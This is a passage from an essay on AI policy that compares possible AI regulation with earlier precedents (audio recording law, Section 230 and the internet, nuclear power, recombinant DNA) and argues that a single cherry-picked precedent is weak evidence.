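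The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required digital audio recorders to stop people from making copies of copies, and made manufacturers pay royalties of 2% on recorders and 3% on blank discs and tapes. But its definition of a recorder left out ordinary computers, and in 1999 a court ruled that it didn't cover a portable MP3 player either, because the player took its music from a computer. People started copying music with devices the Act didn't cover. A compute threshold for AI models could fail in the same way.

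### Whether restraint worked

American companies came to dominate the internet, and social media and review sites probably would not have grown as they did if each post could have led to a lawsuit. Evidence from Europe also suggests that stricter rules hurt websites that relied on advertising. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker (2011) found that after European countries restricted the tracking of internet users, banner advertisements there became about 65% less effective at persuading people to buy. Limiting such tracking was, however, the purpose of the rules.

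It is less clear that restraint caused America's success. The country also had a huge single market, plenty of venture capital and a government-funded network. Regulation helped too. Federal rules made telephone companies let customers connect their own modems and exempted internet providers from charges that would have made going online more expensive.

Restraint also left some people without a remedy. In 1995 somebody posted fake advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. He got threatening calls about every two minutes. Zeran complained repeatedly to America Online, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 protected the company from liability even after it knew about the posts. Early computer security was also poor, and teenagers took down leading websites. Kapoor and Narayanan, who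 generally favour restraint, think it plausible that government action could have reduced the damage.

Some effects of how the internet was regulated are now difficult to undo. Nobody can take back personal data that companies have sold or leaked, and some of the world's richest firms depend on collecting more. Protecting young internet companies from lawsuits was reasonable in 1996, but Congress could have given the protection an expiry date and reconsidered it once the companies had grown. An expiry date might not have changed much, though, since Congress has renewed the cap on nuclear liability each time it was due to expire.

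### How AI compares

| | Nuclear energy, 1946 | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | The internet, 1996 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Little beyond laboratory skills and supplies | Telephone lines and cables, but none for copying software | Advanced chips for training, but little for copying a finished model |
| Ownership | Government | Mostly universities, with public money | Mostly private | Mostly private |
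| Military use | The main concern | Feared, but not on Asilomar's agenda | The network began as a military project | Significant and growing |
| Reversibility | Governments can close plants, but waste and knowledge of weapons remain | Experiments can stop, but an escaped organism might spread | Laws can change, but leaked data and established habits remain | Companies can withdraw models they host, but not models people have downloaded |
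| Speed | At least four years to build a plant in the late 1960s | Nine years from the first experiments to an approved drug | Rapid growth over about a decade | New leading models within months |

None of the three technologies closely matches AI, and the best comparison depends on which stage of AI development a rule would cover. Training a frontier model resembles building a reactor, because it takes scarce equipment and a lot of money, and officials can see who is doing it. Releasing an open model is more like publishing encryption software, which anyone can copy. Testing a model for one dangerous ability is most like the genetic engineering experiments on mice.

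All three comparisons are less reassuring because AI develops so quickly. Nuclear regulators had years to examine a plant while workers built it and still missed important dangers, whereas AI regulators might have a few months. But changing the rules mid-project should cost less for AI than it did for reactors, since a company can often change how it trains or tests a model without demolishing anything.

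### Choosing a precedent

Winter and Bullock use nuclear power to show the harm of overregulation, and nuclear weapons to show that some technologies obviously need regulation. Both points are sound, because power stations and weapons are different technologies. But this shows that people can use nuclear physics to argue for either side, and the California report's choice of tobacco and oil raised a similar problem.

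Suppose there are seven well-known precedents, and each has a 50% chance of seeming to favour regulation, whether or not regulating AI is a good idea. If the precedents are independent, the chance that at least one favours it is

1 − 0.5⁷ ≈ 99%.

Advocates and opponents of regulating AI are equally likely to find a precedent that supports their side. A single well-chosen precedent is therefore almost no evidence, because either side could have found one whether or not it was right.

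Writers can reduce this problem by deciding which features matter before looking at how the cases turned out, and then reporting every case with those features. Even then, they may disagree about the outcomes, because nobody knows how many accidents a lightly regulated nuclear industry would have had, or what the internet would look like if the United States had passed a privacy law in 2000.

A past rule is a safer guide to regulating AI if the reason it worked or failed also applies to AI. Export controls on encryption failed largely because anyone could copy the software and foreign programmers could write their own. The same is true of AI models that people can already download, so the failure is good evidence against trying to restrict them. It is much weaker evidence against controls on advanced chips, which nobody can copy over the internet.
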